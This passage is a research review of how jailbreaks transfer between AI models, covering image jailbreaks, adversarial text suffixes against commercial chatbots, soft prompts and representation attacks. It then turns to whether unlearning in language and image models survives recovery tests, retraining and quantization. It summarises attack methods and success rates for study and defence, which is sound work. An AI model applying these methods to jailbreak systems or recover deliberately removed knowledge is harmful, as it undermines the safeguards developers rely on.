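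Further training weakened the attack. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data worked best on later checkpoints of that model with only a quarter or half a pass more training. After three passes, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the 30 per cent without an attack.

Image jailbreaks sometimes failed to transfer even between models with identical starting weights. Developers can train the projector and the language model together from the start, or train the projector alone first and then both together. Images made on a model trained the first way had no effect on one trained the second way. The researchers infer that how the projector passes image information to the language model is critical for transfer.

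Optimizing an image on several near-copies of the target at once improved transfer. With eight near-copies, the target's score came close to its maximum, except when the target was the model whose projector had first been trained alone. Outsiders have no near-copies of ChatGPT, so this improvement has little bearing on closed systems. It could matter for a company that deploys a lightly fine-tuned version of a public model, because attackers can download the original and other versions of it.

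The researchers do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist, only that they mostly failed to find any despite serious efforts. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, which they say might have produced significantly different findings.

### Counting harmful answers without the image

Niu and colleagues reported in an earlier 2024 paper that jailbreak images did transfer between open multimodal models. Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why the results differ, but suspect the scoring is partly responsible. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal, so a nonsense answer could count. They also gave no success rate for the same requests without the adversarial image.

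The missing baseline matters because the image may have contributed nothing to the reported success rate on LLaVA, about 25 per cent. That rate was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on models that nobody had attacked. They also took one of the published successes, in which LLaVA wrote a fake news article, and sent LLaVA the same request with no image. It wrote almost the same article.

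### How far text jailbreaks transfer

The failure surprised researchers partly because text attacks had seemed to transfer well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short word sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. They reported that sequences found on one model worked on others in every task they tried.

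Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did the same for jailbreaks. They searched for text suffixes on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco, added them to 388 harmful requests, and sent the requests to commercial chatbots. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
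|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The highest figures, in the bottom row, describe an attacker who keeps trying different suffixes. A single suffix succeeded less than half the time on every model. The PaLM-2 figures are also more lenient than the rest, because the researchers drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. (The running text of the paper gives slightly higher rates for the GPT models than its results table, at 87.9 and 53.6 per cent.)

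Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier to attack because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna was an unusually close surrogate for them, and a small model without that training might have been a worse one.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes of this kind on 13 open models. They compared each model's rate of harmful answers with and without the suffix, which avoids the baseline problem. Suffixes often transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. They hardly ever transferred to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling chat models, which had preference training, meaning they learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

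Suffixes fail to transfer partly because they barely work on the surrogate. Those that Meade and colleagues found directly on the larger Llama 2 raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. This doesn't explain the image results, because every image worked on the model it came from.

Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and they note that the companies may have patched their models in the meantime. They object to the belief that adversarial suffixes transfer reliably to any model. Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that text jailbreaks transfer to some models and that safety training strongly affects which ones.

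One of their experiments also shows how a surrogate can mislead. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers from its safety-trained chat version. Across five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent and the original to none, so the two looked equally safe on ordinary tests. But adversarial suffixes jailbroke the copy far more easily, because it had learned the original's refusals without gaining its resistance to attack.

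Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share jailbreaks. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and drew ten answers to each prompt. To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its neighbours in each model, meaning the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity score is the number of neighbours found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If 60 neighbours are the same in both models, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

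When two models had similar representations, a prompt's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. When the representations were dissimilar, it was only sometimes a good predictor. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues trained some surrogates further to make them more similar to their targets, transfer increased, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

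### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation for the contrast between text and images. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer because different models learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, while attacks on a model's internal representations usually don't because each model arranges its representations differently.

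They prove this for a simple case. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, then takes its dot product with a fixed vector $w$ to produce an output:

$$g(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

To make a second network, apply the same rotation $Q$ to both vectors. Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so

$$\tilde g(x)=(Qw)\cdot(Q\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=g(x)$$

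The two networks give the same output for every input, even though their internal numbers differ. If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $r$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot r$ and the second's by $(Qw)\cdot r$. If $r$ can have length at most $\varepsilon$, the choice that raises the first output most is $r=\varepsilon w/\|w\|$, which points along $w$. The share of the effect that carries over to the second network is then

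$$R=\frac{(Qw)\cdot r}{w\cdot r}=\frac{(Qw)\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let $w=(1,0)$ and $\phi(x)=(2,5)$, so the output is 2, and let the attacker add $r=(1,0)$:

| Rotation of second network | Its $w$ | Its representation | Output before attack | Output after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
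| 0° | (1, 0) | (2, 5) | 2 | 3 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−3.33, 4.23) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (−5, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (−2, −5) | 2 | 1 |

At 60 degrees the attack keeps half its effect, at 90 degrees it has none, and at 180 degrees it pushes the output in the opposite direction.

With a random rotation in many dimensions, the angle is almost always close to 90 degrees. $Qw$ then points in a random direction, so $R$ is distributed like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and average $1/H$ each, which makes the typical size of $R$ about $1/\sqrt H$. The average absolute value is a little smaller:

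$$E|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H=4096$, the width of several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gives about 1.2 per cent. The effect also has the wrong sign half the time.

Gupta and colleagues write that the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their formula gives a much slower decline. The average ratio is 2.5 per cent at 1,024 dimensions and 1.2 per cent at 4,096, so it only halves when the dimension quadruples. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large ratio:

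$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

The chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect is at most 1.2 per cent at 1,024 dimensions and less than three in a billion at 4,096.

Real models differ by more than a random rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, and they never compute exactly the same function. The derivation shows that representation attacks can fail to transfer between two models that agree on every input, but not how often this happens in practice.

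### Classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten small image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier mistake pictures of one class for another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to make them. Perturbations added to hidden layers worked much less well on other classifiers, and using up to seven classifiers at once to make them did not seem to help. Of the hidden-layer perturbations, those added at the earliest layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

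This result is also evidence against the idea that an attacker's freedom to choose among so many possible images fully explains why image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer. Even for the 32-by-32-pixel images these classifiers use, the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits, yet attacks on the pixels transferred.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors inserted where word vectors would normally go. These vectors act directly on the model's representations and need not correspond to real words. The researchers made soft prompts on eight models and tried them on other models of the same width, where almost none increased harmful answers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the classifiers, because the search for soft prompts was unstable and often failed on the source model too.

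They then produced 13 closely related models by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three datasets and saving checkpoints during training. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no drop in success rate. Similarly, image jailbreaks partially transferred between near-copies of one multimodal model.

The researchers compared the models' representations using both CKA, which Nie and colleagues applied to image encoders, and the average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same input.

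| Pair of models | CKA | Average cosine similarity | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama 3 model | above 0.99 | above 0.9 | transferred |
| Independently developed models | about 0.4 to 0.99 | below 0.05 | almost never transferred |

Some unrelated models have a CKA close to 1 even though they don't share soft prompts. The derivation suggests this is because CKA ignores rotation, while cosine similarity compares the vectors as they stand. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 1 and a transfer ratio near 1 per cent, so a high CKA between a surrogate and a target is poor evidence that a representation attack will transfer.

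The similarity score that Angell and colleagues used predicts the transfer of text jailbreaks even though it also ignores rotation. This is consistent with the theory, since rotation doesn't affect an attack on the input.

Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that representations become more alike as models grow, which could make representation attacks transfer better. The similarity score that Angell and colleagues used comes from work that argued for such convergence. Models could converge by that score while their vectors remained rotated relative to one another, so this kind of convergence would not be enough to make the attacks transfer.

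### Whether an image counts as an input

An image is an input to a multimodal model, so the proof, read literally, includes image jailbreaks among the attacks that can transfer. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the real input, because developers add the encoder and projector to an existing language model. On this view, an image acts more like a direct disturbance of the language model's activations, which they compare to a brain implant. This analogy is not part of the proof and needs its own evidence.

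They tested whether text jailbreaks transfer between 16 Prismatic models, the suite on which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. They made text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, with no image present. Success on the other models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Transfer seemed stronger when the language model came from the same family, and the image encoder made little or no difference. Models of this type are clearly not immune to all transferred jailbreaks. However, a text suffix is not only a different kind of input from an image but also offers far fewer possibilities, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

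In a second experiment, the researchers gave several models the same 100 pictures and compared the models' internal vectors at different stages. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors by cosine similarity. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar vectors again. The researchers then used only the language model to search for harmful vectors to insert directly after the projector, and these did transfer. They conclude that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

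This agrees with the earlier finding that a different training schedule for the projector prevents transfer. It is harder to reconcile with the soft prompts, which also enter the language model as vectors but did not transfer between independently developed models. The two results would be consistent if the multimodal models had closely related language models. The experiment helps locate the cause, but it does not give outsiders a way to attack a closed system, because a chatbot's users can upload pictures but cannot insert vectors after its projector.

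The projector can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rando and colleagues, which found that image jailbreaks transfer poorly between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start and have no such projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models' image representations also differ too much for jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not test this.

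### Why altered scenes still transfer

The best of the scene-substituting images described earlier succeed on commercial models in more than three quarters of attempts, so images don't always behave like representation attacks, which should fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks transfer and list how these differ from the jailbreaks that don't. Some rely on meaningful visible content, some make the model produce generally toxic text instead of complying with the user's request, and some target one particular output instead of working for every request. They say it is unclear which difference matters.

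The derivation suggests one answer, although nobody has tested it directly. An attack on the input transfers to the extent that two models compute the same function. Multimodal models have all learned to describe pictures, so they largely use the same visual features to recognize a cat. If an attack adds those features to an image, another model should also recognize a cat, because its own encoder and projector convert the image into its own representation. Training does not similarly lead models to stop refusing in response to the same pictures. A search for a picture that stops one model from refusing therefore probably exploits accidents of that model that other models don't share.

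On this reading, transfer depends mainly on whether the models have learned the same response to the feature the attack uses, and less on whether the attack is text or an image. This would also explain why a shared encoder helps an attack that spoils captions but not a jailbreak. The published comparisons can't settle whether this reading is right, because the scene-substituting attacks and the jailbreaks differ in their surrogates, search methods and targets as well as their goals. A fair test would change only the goal and keep the other three fixed.

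Image jailbreaks do sometimes transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attack using an image made on one open model raised the average rate of harmful answers on three small commercial models from 20 to 32 per cent. Part of this increase may come from the text sent with the image. On one set of requests, four open models not used to make the image gave harmful answers about 6 per cent of the time without an attack, 25 per cent with the added text alone and 58 per cent with both. Nearly all of the text's effect came from LLaVA, so the image accounts for most of the increase on the other three models. The paper reports this comparison only for open models, so the image's contribution on the commercial ones is uncertain.

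## Whether unlearning results survive recovery tests and replication

It is hard to prove that unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost a piece of information can behave the same as one that still contains it but has stopped giving it in answers. Researchers therefore use recovery tests, in which they try to bring the information back by rephrasing the question, adding context or briefly retraining the model.

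A later experiment may find less forgetting than the first for three reasons, which discussions of unlearning often fail to distinguish. First, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the result with the same model and test. Second, the result may be reproducible but hold only under that test. Third, the method may pass many tests on one model but fail on another, which matters most when the first model was a surrogate.

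### What the standard test measures

The standard test uses a forget set, which covers what the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which covers similar knowledge that it should keep. Ordinary benchmarks then check its general ability. If $\text{Acc}_f$ and $\text{Acc}_r$ are the model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets, its forgetting score $F$ and retention score $R$ are

$$F=1-\text{Acc}_f,\qquad R=\text{Acc}_r$$

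Neither score means much alone. A model that answers every question with nonsense has a perfect forgetting score and a retention score of zero.

The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and even that model may answer many of the questions correctly. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) removed 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from the 50,000 used to train an image classifier and trained it again. The new classifier still labelled 90.1 per cent of the removed photographs correctly, because it had learned from thousands of similar ones. An unlearning method that reduced this figure to zero would have done more than remove the data. Retraining a large generative model costs too much for most researchers, so they often have to judge unlearning by the accuracy scores alone.

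Those scores don't show whether unlearning removed a fact or only suppressed it. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) demonstrated this in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, so they knew what was in the training data. They then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, accuracy on those questions fell well below 20 per cent, but the model could still complete many of the biographies when given the opening words. After unlearning, the completion score was about 20 points higher for biographies that had appeared ten times as often in training. When the researchers instead trained the models to answer "I don't know", the questions alone would have suggested successful unlearning, but the completion score never fell below 98 per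 cent.

### Ten faces and a small multimodal model

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues gave thirteen unlearning methods the same tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters. They chose ten public figures whose faces the model usually recognised, with 500 photographs of each, and kept a fifth for testing. Each method had to make the model forget Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne but still recognise the other seven.

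The direct question asked for the name of the person in the picture, and a paraphrase was an instruction to identify the person. The yes-or-no question gave the name and asked whether the picture showed that person. For a face in the forget set, the method succeeded if the answer left out the name or, for the yes-or-no question, was anything other than yes. The table gives some of the results in per cent, with general ability averaged over four benchmarks.

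| Method | Part changed | Direct, forgotten | Direct, retained | Yes-or-no, forgotten | Yes-or-no, retained | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22.7 | 81.1 | 2.0 | 99.1 | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | whole model | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 46.6 |
| HFRU | image encoder | 99.7 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 60.5 |
| RAZOR | image encoder | 94.0 | 40.3 | 7.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 |
| MMUnlearner | selected weights | 100 | 86.9 | 59.0 | 99.3 | 60.7 |
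| SLUG | one layer | 95.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 95.0 | 26.3 |

The unedited model already fails to name the three people in 22.7 per cent of photographs, so a forgetting score has to be well above that to be evidence of unlearning. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its old answers less likely, leaves it able to name almost nobody. Lin and colleagues also average the forgetting and retention scores across the three kinds of question, and on this measure gradient ascent gets 50.0 and the unedited model, which has forgotten nothing, gets 50.5. The average can't be used on its own because it barely separates the two.

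HFRU and RAZOR change only the image encoder, and both exceed 90 per cent on direct questions. On yes-or-no questions, HFRU scores 96 per cent and RAZOR scores 7 per cent. HFRU first trains the encoder on wrong labels for the faces to be forgotten. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that describe the person in general terms without the name, and to penalise mistakes about people it should retain. RAZOR selects the layers and attention heads that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set, and edits them in a few steps. The researchers argue that encoder-only methods do better on yes-or-no questions because they alter the visual information itself. HFRU's score fits that explanation, but RAZOR's score shows that editing the encoder is not enough to ensure a good result on those questions.

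RAZOR's forgetting score of 7 per cent may understate how much the model forgot, because the yes-or-no questions always supplied the correct name. A model that answered yes to everything would score 0 per cent for forgetting and 100 per cent for retention. RAZOR comes close to that, answering yes for 93 per cent of the forgotten faces and 95 per cent of the retained ones, although it can name only 40 per cent of the retained people when asked directly. Questions with the wrong name would show whether it recognises the faces or just tends to answer yes. HFRU's result doesn't have this problem, since it usually answers no for the three forgotten people and yes for the other seven. Its language model is unchanged, so the difference must come from the encoder.

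Yes-or-no questions can also be an easier test than direct ones. After unlearning with WGA, a milder form of gradient ascent, the model forgets in 39.7 per cent of direct questions and 76.7 per cent of yes-or-no questions. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations, forgetting rises from 54 per cent on direct questions to 98 per cent on paraphrased ones. But the paraphrasing also cuts retention from 40.6 to 4.1 per cent, so forgetting rises mostly because the model has stopped naming people.

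HFRU's high scores need independent replication, because the researchers who ran this comparison also developed HFRU and took the three kinds of question from their earlier paper on it. The test also covers only questions about photographs. A typed question about Alex Ferguson's career doesn't pass through the image encoder, so HFRU doesn't change the model's answer, which might not satisfy someone who had asked a company to remove information about them.

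### Recovery through context and retraining

Lin and colleagues then added a sentence of background before the direct question. For Alex Ferguson, it described a veteran football coach who had led competitive teams. They also retrained each edited model on part of the forget set, using the original model's answers as labels. One per cent of the training photographs would be about a dozen, or four per person. The figures below are forgetting scores in per cent. HFRU-SFT uses only the first stage of HFRU.

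| Method | Direct | Direct, with context | Direct, after 1% retraining | Direct, after 25% retraining | Yes-or-no, before and after 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.7 | 84.3 | 3.3 | 96.0 → 38.7 |
| HFRU-SFT | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 18.0 | 91.0 → 73.7 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 | 85.0 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 → 2.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 54.7 | 59.0 → 25.0 |
| SLUG | 95.7 | 67.3 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 11.3 → 2.0 |

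Adding context lowered SLUG's forgetting score by 28 points and RAZOR's by 9. It also lowered the unedited model's score by 12, from 22.7 to 10.3, because the extra information makes a face easier to name. RAZOR's drop is therefore no larger than expected from an easier question. SLUG's drop is more than twice the unedited model's, but its retention also rose, from 21.3 to 57.9 per cent, so the context seems to have restored much of SLUG's general ability to name people along with the three forgotten names.

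Retraining on 1 per cent of the forget data had a much larger effect. It cut SLUG's forgetting score by more than 80 percentage points, to 13.0, so the edited model then named the three people more often than the unedited model did. The dozen retraining photographs showed only those three people, but the model also regained the ability to name others, and its retention rose from 21.3 to 82.0 per cent. This is strong evidence that SLUG had suppressed naming in general rather than removed particular faces. HFRU's forgetting score on direct questions was still 84.3 per cent, but its yes-or-no score fell by more than half.

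Retraining could teach a model the names from scratch, in which case recovery would not show what the model had kept. At 1 per cent this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because HFRU-SFT and MMUnlearner received the same amount of retraining and still failed to name the three people in at least 99 per cent of cases. The objection is much stronger at 25 per cent, or about 100 photographs per person. After that much retraining, HFRU names the forgotten people 97 per cent of the time, but its retention has dropped to 47 per cent. Measuring how much the retraining teaches would require using the same photographs to train a model that had never known these faces.

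Retraining on up to 1,000 pictures from an unrelated dataset did not bring the names back. Forgetting scores rose, but retention fell sharply too, so the models had become worse at naming people in general. In the image generators discussed earlier, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated data could restore an erased concept.

All of these results come from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is itself a surrogate for larger multimodal models. They show that a model can pass the direct test and still quickly recover what it was meant to forget. Whether a model with a hundred times the parameters would recover as quickly after SLUG, or whether HFRU would keep its advantage there, remains untested in these experiments. The researchers also simplified some details of the methods to make the comparison uniform, which they say may slightly affect the absolute scores.

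### When a recovery test supplies the knowledge

The worry about retraining also applies to language models, where it has led to broader criticism of unlearning research. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that current tests can make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

The unlearning method RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64.4 per cent to 29.9, where guessing would give 25. Other researchers then retrained the model on five examples from the retain set, and its accuracy rose to 62.4 per cent. If those examples contained none of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, the model must have kept it.

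That inference requires the forget and retain sets to be independent, and Feng and colleagues found that they are not in TOFU, a popular benchmark whose questions cover 200 invented authors. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained a model on some of them. The model was released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known the authors. Its accuracy still improved significantly on held-out questions about other authors, which shouldn't happen if the questions have nothing in common. A model retrained on TOFU's retain set could therefore improve on the forget set without remembering anything about it.

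Prompts can also supply information. One recovery test searches for a string of 100 tokens that improves the model's answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry up to

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

Each four-choice answer takes 2 bits to specify, so the correct answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The string is long enough to encode them all, but that doesn't show that it does, especially as the search used fewer than ten questions.

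Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a string. Putting the string in front of questions to the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the model. This is reasonable, but the string may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

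The form of the answer can matter even more. In one test of an unlearned model, the optimised string gave 53.9 per cent accuracy when the researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, which suggests that most of the knowledge survived. When the model had to write an answer in words, accuracy was 26.3 per cent, almost what guessing would give. In another comparison, RMU made correct free-text answers harder to elicit on two of three subjects, whereas NPO, which trains a model to disfavour its old answers, tended to make them easier to elicit than in the original model.

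These are failures of the test, and they don't show that unlearning works. The researchers recommend that each evaluation state how much information the recovery attempt could add and cover the ways people will use the model. Their experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and a small number of methods, which is enough to show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

### Edited CLIP encoders inside Stable Diffusion

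Unlearning on CLIP itself allows a more direct test of transfer, because researchers can put the edited text encoder straight into Stable Diffusion. *CLIPErase* and *MUNBa* both include this test.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) designed CLIPErase to break the link between images and captions of a chosen thing. For image vectors $u_n$ and caption vectors $v_n$ from the forget set, training lowers their average similarity

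$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}u_n\cdot v_n$$

CLIPErase also applies CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss to the retain set and penalises changes from the original model's output on that set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 86.1 per cent to zero on the forget set and rose from 72.9 to 91.0 per cent on the retain set. The rise probably comes from further training on the same categories, so it doesn't measure how well CLIPErase preserves what CLIP knew before.

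Yang and colleagues then removed four objects and put the edited text encoders into Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures from 50 captions per object and checked for the object with an automatic detector. The detector found apples in every picture made with the original encoder and in 2 per cent of those made with the edited one. Detection fell from 90 to 8 per cent for bicycles, from 84 to 6 for chairs and from 88 to 6 for elephants. The edit clearly carried over to the generator when the caption described the object openly. The evidence that the rest of each scene survived is mainly example pictures.

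MUNBa, by Wu and Harandi (2024), addresses a conflict between two training gradients. The gradient that removes the forget set often points partly against the one that preserves everything else, and the longer gradient dominates their sum. MUNBa scales both to the same length before adding them. Suppose the preservation gradient is (10, 0) and the forgetting gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), each pointing in the direction that improves its own goal. Their sum is (9.4, 0.8), and a step in that direction makes forgetting worse, because its dot product with the forgetting gradient is −5. After scaling, the sum is (0.4, 0.8), whose dot product with each unit-length gradient is 0.4, so both goals improve equally.

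Wu and Harandi tested MUNBa on CLIP with photographs of cat and dog breeds. Unlearning one breed reduced CLIP's accuracy on that breed from 52.2 to 2.5 per cent, while accuracy on general photographs fell only from 60.1 to 59.4 per cent. After CLIP unlearned three breeds, its accuracy on them was still 32.5 per cent, down from 73.4. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, a classifier placed none of the generated pictures in the forgotten class. But the edit also changed the response to at least one prompt unrelated to the forgetting. When prompted for a photo of a Persian, the original generator drew a rug, while the version with the edited encoder drew a cat.

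Neither experiment put the swapped encoder through a recovery test. Wu and Harandi report that adversarial prompts defeated MUNBa only 3.5 per cent of the time, but they had applied MUNBa directly to the image generator to remove nudity and did not test the generator with the edited CLIP encoder this way. Later work on text encoders, discussed above, attacked the complete generator and found that resistance varied greatly between generators.

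The two studies also don't test multimodal language models, which Yang and colleagues name as future work. An edited CLIP that no longer matches a photograph to its caption may still produce a distinctive vector for the photograph, and a projector trained on such vectors could pass that information to the language model. It is an open question whether this happens, and the image-generation results can't answer it because they use only CLIP's text encoder.

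### Repeating the experiments

A result can also fail to reproduce when the model stays the same. For MUBox, Li and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published from 2019 to 2024 in leading venues. Code was available for 28 (57.1 per cent). Another 15 (30.6 per cent) reported experiments without releasing code, and the other six were purely theoretical. Of the 28 with code, 12 gave full instructions, 14 partial ones and two none. Some of the code needed debugging before it would run.

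These counts indicate how difficult replication would be, not how many results are wrong. The team checked the papers for code and instructions but did not rerun each paper's original experiments. They implemented 23 methods, including full retraining, and ran them in new settings with the original papers' hyperparameters.

The results varied considerably with what the classifier had to forget. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten photographs, then on new test photographs. An ideal method would match full retraining on both.

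| Method | Part of one class | Random photographs from all classes | One whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.4 / 93.0 | 90.1 / 92.9 | 0 / 84.2 |
| Unrolling | 99.4 / 92.5 | 100 / 93.2 | 0 / 83.4 |
| SSD | 0 / 82.4 | 52.0 / 50.1 | 0 / 83.8 |
| Boundary Shrink | 22.5 / 82.8 | 100 / 93.2 | 21.8 / 83.1 |

Unrolling and SSD nearly match full retraining when the classifier must forget a whole class, the most popular setting in earlier studies. When it must forget random photographs, Unrolling leaves it fully accurate on those photographs, and SSD ruins the classifier. A paper that tested only whole classes could therefore be entirely reproducible and still be a poor guide to how its method performs in other settings. SSD's failure may be partly due to its sensitivity to hyperparameters, which the team did not adjust for each setting. The tests also used classifiers of small images,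 so the percentages are weak evidence about Qwen or Stable Diffusion.

### Training order and quantization

Two models trained on the same data can differ in how they forget. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study unlearning methods that use only the forget set. They prove that, in a simple linear model, gradient ascent magnifies the differences that training order leaves between models.

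A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows why. Let its error on the item to be forgotten be $(\theta-y)^2$. Each step of gradient ascent increases that error:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+2\eta(\theta-y)$$

Two models trained in different orders start at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$ and leaves a difference of $(1+2\eta)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. With $\eta=0.1$, the gap grows by a fifth at every step, so a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.62 after ten steps and 3.8 after twenty. Since the two models move apart, they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

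The researchers tested for the same effect in Llama and Qwen language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets but put the safety data first, second, third or last. Then they ran one pass of unlearning on the safety data with each of three methods. In Llama 8B with gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the safety data had come last. The effect on a mathematics benchmark also varied by more than 20 percentage points across orders.

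Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use retained data, such as RAZOR and SLUG, from their theorem. They also did not measure which order of training stages brought a model closest to full retraining. But their results show that surrogates can mislead for reasons other than size. To predict how a commercial model will forget, an outsider would need to know that order, which companies seldom publish in full.

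Developers may also quantize a model after unlearning, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and takes less memory. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, a simple 4-bit scheme rounds every weight in the row to a multiple of 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.12 to 0.09. Both values round to 0.1, so the edit to that weight disappears.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) measured recovery after simulated 4-bit quantization of Llama-3-8B. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model answered 2.8 per cent of the TOFU questions it was meant to forget, and quantization raised that to 26.2 per cent. The rate rose from 3.7 to 21.2 per cent with SCRUB and from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent with GradDiff, two other unlearning methods. Accuracy on retained questions hardly changed. The effect is specific to unlearning that trains a small adapter, a set of extra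 weights attached to the frozen model. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model before quantizing it, the 4-bit recovery did not appear.

They also conclude that 8-bit quantization is harmless because every method then scores zero on the forgotten questions, but their own figures make this doubtful. NPO had failed to unlearn and still answered 63.6 per cent of the questions at full precision and 61.3 per cent at 4 bits, but scored zero at 8 bits. If the rounding were harmless, NPO should have stayed near 60 per cent, so the 8-bit simulation probably damaged the model's answers or the measurement.

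SalUn, one of the better methods, had 5.1 per cent recovery on the first random seed but averaged 10.0 per cent over three seeds. Khan and Sohel's own method kept recovery near 4 per cent on every seed. However, it also made the model forget nearly everything else, lowering accuracy on retained questions to under 5 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent for gradient ascent.

### Above 13 billion parameters

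Most of this evidence comes from small models. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) wrote in *UCD* that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the existing methods in their comparison on a model larger than Llama 2 7B. They ran these methods on the 13-billion-parameter version, but on the 70-billion-parameter version the stronger ones ran out of memory even with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Yu and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model, and none of the unlearning studies described here changes the weights of a larger language model.

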